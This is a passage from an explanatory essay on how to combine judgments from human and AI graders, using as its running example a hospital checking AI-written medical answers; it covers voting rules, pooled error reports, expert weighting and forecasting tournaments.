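Researchers have recently applied these ideas to AI models, with disappointing results for the original rule. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), Ai, Pan and colleagues estimated the models' forecasts of each other's answers from how often the models agreed across a whole set of questions, rather than asking the models for forecasts.

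With two options, this turns the surprisingly popular rule into a weighted vote in which a model that usually agrees with the others gets less weight. That is a bad idea if the models are better than chance and make independent errors, because the most accurate models then agree with the others most often. Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the weights, so that a model counts for more if it usually agrees with the rest. They simulated four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%:

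| Method | Accuracy with two options |
|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular rule | 79.9% |
| Majority vote | 85.1% |
| Best single model | 90.3% |
| Reversed rule | 90.5% |
| Ideal weights | 91.4% |

The reversed rule also helped a little with real models. When four models from 2024 judged which of two AI answers was better, the rule was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote. Using the rule's verdicts to estimate each model's accuracy, and weighting the models accordingly, raised the figure to 73.7%.

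This result doesn't show that human forecasts are useless. The simulation contained no questions designed to mislead most of the models, so the original rule had no misleading majorities to correct. An agreement rate averaged over many questions also can't show that a particular question will mislead most graders. A person's forecast can be specific to one answer. For example, a student who notices an outdated dose in an answer can predict that classmates will miss it.

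Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tried what they call a variant of the rule on AI marks for 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. At all three universities, the variant agreed less well with human markers than a plain average did. But it chose the mark to which the models together gave the highest probability, rather than a mark that was more popular than expected, so it did not test the rule directly. The three models also shared many of their errors, which would have limited any way of combining them.

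### When no rule helps

Forecasts can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. If none of the nine students has learned that two drugs interact, any difference between their votes and their forecasts will be due to chance or to something unrelated to the interaction.

The surprisingly popular rule can also fail when a few students know the truth but misjudge their classmates. Suppose two of the nine know about the interaction and mark the answer "unsafe", while the other seven expect 10% of marks to be "unsafe". If the two realise most of the class hasn't covered the topic, they might forecast 25%. The average forecast is then 13%, below the actual 22%, and the rule correctly rejects the answer. If they assume everyone has covered it and forecast 80%, the average rises to 26%, and the rule approves the answer.

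The rule can also favor a mistaken minority. Two students who misremember an interaction and think few others know about it would also forecast 25%, causing the hospital to reject a safe answer. The rule works only if students who think they know something unusual are right often enough.

The hospital could check this by adding the forecast question to its test, which would add only seconds to the ten minutes it takes to read each answer. Only the answers on which the rule and the majority differ would show which is better. If the 50 answers include just three or four of these, the hospital would need a larger test before letting a minority decide.

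## Finding errors by pooling reports instead of votes

The "surprisingly popular" rule uses votes and forecasts to guess whether a minority is right. If the two students who object to an AI answer also write down what is wrong with it, the hospital can check whether they are right. Voting suits a panel that must agree on a verdict, but a panel looking for errors can use every report, because one correct report can catch a dangerous dose that everyone else missed.

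### The chance that someone notices

Suppose each grader has a probability p of spotting a particular error, and graders miss it independently. One grader misses it with probability 1 − p, and all n graders miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance that at least one grader finds the error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten students each independently have a 20% chance of spotting an outdated dose, at least one of them finds it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A majority vote would catch it less than 1% of the time, because at least six of them would have to spot it.

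False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each student wrongly flags a sound answer 5% of the time, ten students will together flag about 40% of sound answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

| Graders | At least one finds the error | A majority finds the error | At least one flags a sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.6% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | <0.1% | 64% |

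### Paying someone to check the reports

Someone competent has to separate the real errors from the false alarms. The hospital could afford this by hiring eight students per answer instead of nine, which would leave $1,667 of its $15,000. Suppose 50 of the 500 answers contain a dangerous error and the students' rates are the same as above. About 42 of the dangerous answers and 151 of the sound ones would then get at least one flag. The $1,667 would pay for just under three minutes of a specialist's time on each flagged answer.

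If the specialist judged every report correctly, the hospital would catch 83% of the dangerous answers. Having a specialist read all 500 answers in full would also cost $15,000, and would be better only if that specialist noticed more than 83% of the errors unaided.

Three minutes may be enough if a reported error is easier to confirm than to find. A specialist looking for any error has to consider every claim in an answer. If a student reports that the third paragraph gives ten times the recommended dose, the specialist only has to look up one number. A report that the answer "sounds too reassuring" saves much less time, because the specialist has to reread the answer and think about which patients it might mislead. The hospital should therefore ask students to mark the wrong sentence and explain why it is wrong.

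It could also reduce the checking by ignoring answers that only one student flags. With ten students, requiring two flags lowers the share of sound answers that need checking from 40% to 9%, but it also lowers the share of errors found from 89% to 62%.

### Why the formula can promise too much

Software designers have long used this formula to decide how many people should look for confusing features in a product. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies of computer programs and automated phone services. On average, one person had a 0.31 probability of revealing a given problem, so five people would find 84% of the problems. But the probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 between groups, so five people might find anywhere from 47% to 99%.

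One of these studies, *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992), compared three groups of people with different amounts of training. The groups inspected a printed script of a phone call in which a bank customer tries to transfer $1,000. The script had 16 known problems. For example, the system asked for the amount in cents, and it let the customer enter all the details before saying that the transfer was not allowed.

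| Who looked for problems | One person found | A group found | Formula's prediction for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 computer science students with no training in interface design | 22% | 51% (five people) | 71% |
| 19 usability specialists | 41% | 87% (five people) | 93% |
| 14 usability specialists who also knew phone systems | 60% | 90% (three people) | 94% |

Each increase in relevant expertise helped. Five students together found fewer problems than one specialist who knew phone systems, and fourteen students were needed to find more than 75% of them.

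The formula overestimated what a group of students would find because they tended to miss the same problems. About 68% of them noticed that the error message came too late, but only 3% noticed that callers did not need to press the # key after every entry. When the formula uses each problem's own detection rate instead of the 22% average, it predicts that five students will find 49% of the problems, close to the 51% they found. The hospital would also overestimate what its panel would find if it planned the panel around an average detection rate that combined obvious and subtle errors.

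None of the 31 students noticed that the system used "enter" and "press" for the same action, although 57% of the specialists in phone systems did. If p is zero, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is also zero, however large n is, so adding more students won't find an error that none of them knows enough to notice. Adding one person who has the knowledge may be enough, since the others don't have to agree.

Specialists can also learn from other people's reports. Nielsen added six of the 16 problems to his original list after reading what the participants had found.

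The overlap between reports gives a rough idea of how many errors remain. If there are N errors and each student independently finds each one with probability p, a student finds Np errors on average and a pair finds Np(2 − p) different ones, so the ratio of the pair's count to the student's is 2 − p. Suppose an average student finds 10 errors in a batch of answers and an average pair finds 16. Then p is 2 − 1.6, or 0.4, and N is 10/0.4, or 25. Nielsen and Landauer found that such estimates varied widely with two or three people and were reasonably stable with about six.

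The hospital should treat the estimate as a minimum, because errors that nobody can see don't affect the overlap between reports. When Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to the students' results, it gave a total of 12 problems, but the 31 students had together found 15 of the 16 that existed.

### Reviewers of scientific papers and computer code

Experienced reviewers working alone also miss most errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Of the nine major errors in each paper, the reviewers reported an average of 2.58 in the first, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

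At the first paper's rate of 29%, the formula predicts that three reviewers together would find 64% of the major errors. The true figure was probably lower, because some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often found biased randomization, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected the papers reported it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject them.

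Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and found that training made little difference.

Reviewers varied a lot in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of scientific publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find each error, and had found errors independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers may have been more skilled, and some may have stopped looking once they had seen enough.

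At least one reviewer in an earlier *BMJ* test did stop early. The journal had inserted eight errors into a paper, and none of 300 reviewers reported more than five. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the authors wanted more comments. Stopping there is sensible when the goal is to reject a paper, but it can leave other errors unreported. If the hospital plans to correct AI answers instead of just withholding them, it should tell students to keep reading after they find the first mistake.

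Researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities, such as places where an attacker could slip commands into the database. None of the developers found all seven. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley that includes this study, reports that neither experience nor education was correlated with how effective the reviewers were.

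This result is compatible with Nielsen's because the two studies measured different kinds of experience. Nielsen's specialists had experience in the kind of inspection he asked them to do, whereas a developer can build websites for years without searching for security holes. With only 30 developers, the study could also have missed a modest benefit of experience.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. If the hospital pays students for each error they report, some could earn more just by flagging more sentences. Paying only for confirmed errors would be safer.

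### Errors in AI-written medical answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) used pooled reports on a task much like the hospital's. They had medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They also gave the answers to OpenAI's GPT-5. Medical experts and a separate group of fact-checkers reviewed every section of an answer on which the graders disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

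| Who looked for errors | Share of errors found | Share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (6) | 37% | 90% |
| Students (6) | 22% | 89% |
| Medical professionals (8) | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 90% |

These figures treat the medical experts' decisions as correct. The average human grader found 21% of the errors, almost the same as the 0.2 in the invented example above. The true share is probably lower, because the experts saw only 35 sections that nobody had flagged, all from answers in which a model had been told to insert an error. Any errors in other unflagged sections were not counted.

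The medical professionals found the fewest errors, but this doesn't show that medical training makes people worse at the task. The groups read different sections, which Cecil and Freedman had not assigned at random. The students and AI researchers also had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. The hospital might therefore get more reports from its specialists if it required them to look things up too.

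GPT-5's score benefited because its own reports helped determine which sections the experts reviewed. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again and scored the new reports against the existing decisions, it typically found 67% of the errors. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found 59%, still far more than the average person.

Requiring the human graders to agree would have hidden nearly all the errors. The graders who read a section unanimously reported an error in only six cases, while the medical experts confirmed errors in 692 of the 834 sections they reviewed. If Cecil and Freedman had scored GPT-5 only on sections where the human graders agreed, just 2% of its reports would have seemed right.

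But checking the reports was harder than looking up a number. In 12% of their judgments, the medical experts initially said they would need to do more research. The instructions told them to assume the graders' comments were correct, and after reading the comments, they marked almost all of these sections as errors. Some may have trusted a persuasive comment instead of confirming the error. The fact-checkers, who had to find evidence, confirmed errors in only 596 of the same 834 sections. The hospital's specialist should likewise check a source before accepting a student's report.

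AI graders can also find more errors together than the best one finds alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the effort needed to check all the reports is unknown. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that could measure false alarms. For each of two fields, AI systems review 15 unaltered papers and 45 with planted errors.

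People may report errors that AI systems miss. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs of scientific papers. This makes a panel of both promising, though graders could also flag different paragraphs because some of their reports are false alarms.

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. A grader who reads an answer sentence by sentence may not notice that a warning is missing. The hospital could ask some students to read only the patient's question and list what a safe answer should mention, then compare their lists with the AI answer.

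## Whether credentials, experience or test scores identify accurate judges

Paying for a few top specialists makes sense only if a hospital can tell beforehand which specialists are accurate. It could judge them by their qualifications, seniority or reputation, or it could test them. Qualifications often distinguish experts from novices, but seniority and reputation only weakly predict which of two experts is more accurate.

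### When experience improves accuracy

Kahneman had mostly studied errors in judgment, while Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience builds reliable intuition under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that regularly go with particular outcomes, and people need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

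Some nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions. They could recognise babies who were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about specific cases and found the nurses were using real cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a stock's price, the price would already reflect it.

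Misleading feedback can make experience harmful. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, without washing hands between patients, and the patients then fell ill, which seemed to confirm the intuitions.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of task. Kahneman and Klein list the professions that Shanteau reviewed:

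| Experienced professionals did well | Did well on some tasks only | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Physicians, nurses, auditors | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

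Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job but not others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. A cardiologist may likewise be excellent at treating patients but have little practice at checking AI answers, and may never learn whether an answer they approved harmed anyone.

### Years in practice

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of judgments by 4,607 clinicians about mental health and other psychological questions. Clinicians with more training or clinical experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group only about 53% of the time.

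Psychologists and psychiatrists are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, and a review of physicians more broadly found that performance often declined with experience. *Systematic review* (Choudhry et al., 2005) examined 62 evaluations of how physicians' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice. Physicians with more years in practice did worse on every outcome in 32 evaluations and on some outcomes in another 13. Only two evaluations found that performance rose with experience and did not fall again later.

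These counts show the direction of the difference but not its size. They also don't show that practice itself makes doctors worse, because doctors who have practised for longer also trained longer ago. How long ago they trained may matter more to the hospital, because a senior specialist who learned an outdated dose as a student may be the grader most likely to approve an AI answer that gives it. Blanchard and colleagues likewise found that adopting the most senior general practitioner's diagnosis lowered accuracy.

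### Reputation and academic rank

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether experts know which of their colleagues will be most accurate. They held six workshops for 123 people working in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. After brief introductions, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to do. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed them and answered again.

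Participants largely agreed about who would do well. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 with their colleagues' ratings of them, even in groups where most people had just met. But the ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. Correlations between people's ratings and the size of their errors (negative when higher-rated people made smaller errors) ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. None was statistically significant.

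These results don't rule out a link between reputation and accuracy, because each correlation came from only 13 to 25 people and would have had to reach about 0.4 in the largest group, or 0.55 in the smallest, to be significant. Weighted by workshop size, the correlations average −0.18 in both rounds, which suggests that people with better reputations were slightly more accurate. Tests of five to ten questions also measure accuracy poorly, which would hide part of any relationship. Still, a group's average estimate after discussion was usually at least as accurate as its best-regarded member had been before discussion.

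*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Accuracy did not clearly differ by title, age or employer, but people who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better at judging how uncertain their own answers were.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), 208 academics forecast the results of an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under 18 pay schemes and forms of encouragement. The academics saw the results for three of these and forecast the other 15. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations were no more accurate, although the group had expected them to be, and neither were those who had written a paper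 on the topic.

### Experts compared with novices

The studies above mostly compare qualified people with each other. They have passed similar exams, so their knowledge varies less than the general public's, which makes experience and test scores poor guides to who among them is more accurate. A medical degree can still be a good reason to prefer a doctor over a layperson, even if seniority is little help in choosing between doctors.

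Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, found a large gap of this kind. They asked 127 economics professors and 1,024 members of the German public to predict what share of Germans would favor more spending on schools. The survey's respondents received different information about current spending:

| Survey respondents | Actual support | Professors' average prediction | Public's average prediction |
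|---|---|---|---|
| Received no information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Learned the current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could look it up | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors' average predictions were off by about 14 points and the public's by about 27. Professors who specialised in the economics of education did no better than other professors. This is weak evidence that narrow specialisation doesn't matter, because only about 8% of the professors, or roughly ten people, had published in that field. Specialists also clearly outperformed people from outside their field on the GPQA science questions and the skin biopsies.

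The size of the experts' advantage can depend on what the graders have to do. In their experiment, DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from students and online workers. The academics' forecasts were closer to the results, but the other groups ranked the 15 conditions about as well. The online workers' average forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics. The workers often forecast too low for every condition, which doesn't affect a ranking. Similarly, students who are too lenient might correctly tell the hospital which of two AI models is better but still approve unsafe answers from both.

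The hospital should test students as well as specialists. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* explains that a test without novices can't show whether experts have any special skill. If everyone scores 95%, the test may just be easy. If specialists and students both score 55%, either the test is too hard or the specialists have no advantage at this task.

### Choosing graders by test

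In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, past accuracy identified good forecasters better than rank did. People who forecast one condition well tended to forecast the others well, especially among the non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used past accuracy and signs of effort and confidence to pick out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. Individually, these students were 15% more accurate than the academics on forecasts that were not used to select them.

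*Improving face identification with specialist teams* found that choosing people by their scores on screening tests made groups modestly better at matching faces, and that combining their answers improved accuracy further.

How much the hospital would gain from its 50-answer test depends on how much the students differ. For a student who is right 70% of the time, luck alone typically moves the score by about 6.5 percentage points, which is a variance of 42. If the students' true accuracies have a variance of v, also in squared percentage points, the five highest scorers out of eighteen should beat the average student by about:

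1.15 × v / √(v + 42)

The factor is 1.15 because the top five of eighteen scores lie, on average, 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. If the students' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, v is 64 and the top five are about 7 points better than average, which is more than the five or six points needed for five selected students to be as good as nine unselected ones. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, the gain is about 2 points, and the hospital should skip the test and hire more students.

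### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, who studies how to use expert judgment in risk analysis, developed the *Classical Model*, which uses test results to decide how much weight each expert's judgments get. Experts first answer *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. The questions ask for quantities, such as how many patients out of 1,000 will have a bad reaction to a drug. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance it is below the middle one and a 5% chance it is above the high one.

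The method then gives each expert two scores. *Calibration* measures whether the true value falls in each part of the expert's ranges as often as it should. *Information* measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert who says that between 0 and 1,000 patients will react is certain to be right but gives no useful information.

For N seed questions, the calibration score is:

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

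Here pᵢ is the expected share of true values in each of the four intervals (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), sᵢ is the actual share, and χ² has three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, differ from the expected shares by at least this much. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cutoff.

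Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. The information scores are invented:

| Expert | True values below, in the lower part, in the upper part and above the range | Calibration | Information | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 80% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 19% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 1% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight because six of the ten true values fell outside them. Overconfidence like this is common. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate.

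The hospital's graders give verdicts rather than quantities, but they could state the probability that each answer is unsafe. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to language models in a similar way. The weights could distinguish models that were right equally often but assigned very different probabilities to the right answer.

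### Does performance weighting work?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in the 33 studies. Cooke's weights did better in all but one, but the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises the same objection to an earlier set of 45 comparisons, and adds that they measured success by the product of Cooke's own two scores, which may have favored his method.

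Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored them on the rest. Cooke's weights still did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. They were less well calibrated but much more informative, so the result depends on how much one values narrow ranges. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether invasive fish could settle in Lake Erie, also found that the weights lost some of their advantage on new questions but still beat equal ones.

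Another objection is that the tests are too short. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten seed questions can't show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. In the example above, expert B's calibration score would rise from 0.10 to 0.83 if two of the ten true values, one below its range and one above, had fallen inside. A short test can still identify an expert who is as overconfident as C, but it is a poor basis for precise weights.

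### Choosing graders without an answer key

Creating the hospital's answer key would cost $4,500. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, propose a method that doesn't need one, which is to choose the people whose verdicts most often match everyone else's. When there are two options, two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are independent, then:

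chance of agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A student who is right 80% of the time will agree with one who is right 70% of the time on 62% of answers. A student who is right 60% of the time will agree with that same 70% student on only 54%. More accurate people agree with others more often, as long as the others are usually right.

Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four sets of judgments with known answers:

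| Task | People | Items | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Recognising melanoma | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting political events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Choosing the larger of two cities | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 judgments per person were enough to identify the better performers. If the hospital selected students this way, it could use the $4,500 it saved to have eight of them grade each remaining answer instead of five.

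The method fails on questions that most people get wrong, because agreeing with the majority then means being wrong. In the earlier example, students are right 80% of the time on easy answers but 30% of the time on the hardest fifth. If a specialist who is right 90% of the time on both joins them, the specialist will agree with a student on 66% of all answers, the same rate at which two students agree with each other, despite being 20 percentage points more accurate overall. If the specialist were no better than the students on easy answers, the specialist would agree with them only 61% of the time and look like the worst grader in the group.

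An older method has the same weakness. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that estimates the right answers and each grader's error rates together:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each item as provisionally correct.
2. Use these verdicts to estimate how often each grader approves unsafe answers and rejects safe ones.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is unsafe, giving more weight to graders with lower estimated error rates.
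4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

The algorithm estimates the two kinds of error separately, so it can correct for a student who approves almost everything. It can also give less weight to students who mark at random. But it assumes that, for any given right answer, graders err independently of one another, so it treats a mistake that most of them share as correct.

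Suppose one specialist and eight students grade 500 answers, 50 of which are dangerous. All nine catch the same 30 dangerous answers, only the specialist catches the other 20, and nobody rejects a safe answer. The algorithm will classify only 30 answers as dangerous, rate the students as flawless and count the specialist's other 20 catches as false alarms.

Giving the algorithm correct error rates would not solve this. Suppose 10% of answers are dangerous, each student misses 40% of those, and the specialist is 100 times as likely to flag a dangerous answer as a safe one. Even with these figures, the algorithm will put the chance of danger below 1% when only the specialist objects, because it treats the eight students' approvals as independent evidence. The hospital should therefore use agreement to find careless students, but have someone check the reason for a specialist's objection before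 overruling it.

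## Small elite teams and large crowds in forecasting

Unlike the hospital, forecasters don't have to pay specialists to create an answer key, because events show who was right. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) calls contests between forecasters "level-playing-field competitions". These contests provide some of the best evidence on whether a few proven judges can beat a large crowd.

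### The Brier score

Forecasters in these contests give probabilities, and the *Brier score* measures how far the probabilities were from what happened. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if it didn't). *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 90% likely. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5 when there are two outcomes.

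Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², where lower is better. The slope with respect to q is 4(q − p), so the score is lowest when q equals p. Someone who believes 80% but says 95% to sound decisive will score worse on average.

A score on one question is weak evidence of skill. In September 2011, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, the past rate of such events, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

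### The Good Judgment Project

That question came from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university research groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts of world events, and the Good Judgment Project won. Its forecasters needed a bachelor's degree but no background in world politics. They answered questions such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, and could change their forecasts until each question closed.

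In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training. It then took the top 2%, called them *superforecasters* and put them in five teams of twelve for the second year. Mellers and colleagues report these average Brier scores for the second year:

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
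| Working alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored about 0.53. Superforecasters did about as well in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone did in the last week, when the outcome was usually much clearer.

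### Selection, teams, training and effort

Scores from the middle two weeks roughly show what each part of the program contributed. Training improved the average score of people working alone by 0.03. Putting trained people in teams improved the average by another 0.08, and superforecasters beat trained teams by a further 0.09.

The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news articles and questioned each other's reasoning. The scores are for individuals, however, and discussion can improve individual forecasts without improving the group's average forecast.

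The last 0.09 is harder to explain because superforecasters differed from the others in several ways at once. They had done well before, had better teammates, and worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions instead of 61.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined which factors went with accuracy among 743 of the project's other forecasters:

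| Factor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Score on a test of pattern recognition | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Training | 0.17 |

Frequent updating had the strongest relationship with accuracy, but only teams and training were randomly assigned, so people who updated often may also have been more interested or more able. Updating helps partly because later forecasts draw on later news. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, updating was no longer related to accuracy, but the other factors were still strongly related to it.

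Some of the differences between forecasters lasted. After the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had answered about 15 each, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years. Part of that gap probably came from teams and training, since many forecasters stayed in the same experimental condition.

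If superforecasters had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports some decline, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Moving superforecasters to elite teams could have hidden a larger decline, so neither result shows how well they would have done without the move.

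### Pooled superforecasters and pooled crowds

An individual superforecaster's lead over untrained individuals doesn't show that a group of superforecasters would beat a large crowd. The blog Entropic Thoughts summarises an analysis that attributes about three-fifths of that lead to less noise, meaning random scatter in forecasts, and most of the rest to better information. A large crowd could make up much of the difference in noise by averaging its forecasts.

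*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared pooled forecasts on 136 questions from the tournament's final season. Some forecasters worked in teams and gave probabilities. Others traded alone in a *prediction market*, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of $30 for a contract that pays $100 means the market's forecast is 30%.

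| How the forecasts were pooled | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of people in teams | 0.166 | 0.228 |
| Weighted average of people in teams | 0.156 | 0.203 |
| Prediction market | 0.173 | 0.215 |

Superforecasters did better than ordinary forecasters with every method, although there were only 139 of them in teams and 122 in the market, compared with 430 and 404. Two elite teams, or 24 to 28 people, were enough to beat the larger crowd. The researchers tried ten pairs, and the simple average of every pair beat even the crowd's weighted average.

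The market result suggests that teamwork was not essential to the superforecasters' lead. Neither group of traders worked in teams that season, yet the superforecasters' score was 20% lower.

Superforecasters must also have had less shared error than the crowd, because averaging 430 forecasts removes nearly all individual error and a group of about 25 couldn't do better otherwise. The scores support this. Both groups were well calibrated, so events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But the superforecasters gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't, which takes information that a crowd can't gain by averaging.

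The comparison still favored the superforecasters in two ways. Nearly all of them had at least a year's practice, while about 62% of the ordinary forecasters had joined the project that season. Each superforecaster also made more forecasts. At the second year's rates, a superforecaster made about 740 in a season and a member of an ordinary team about 100, so 139 superforecasters would have made more forecasts than 430 ordinary team members. A hospital that hired a few excellent graders and had them reread every answer several times would have to pay for the extra hours.

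The tournament provides less evidence about subject experts. Atanasov and colleagues cite a finding that superforecasters in teams were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The analysts' forecasts were combined through a prediction market, which may explain part of the difference. When the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to two kinds of market, one kind had Brier scores 14% lower than the other.

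### How many people to select

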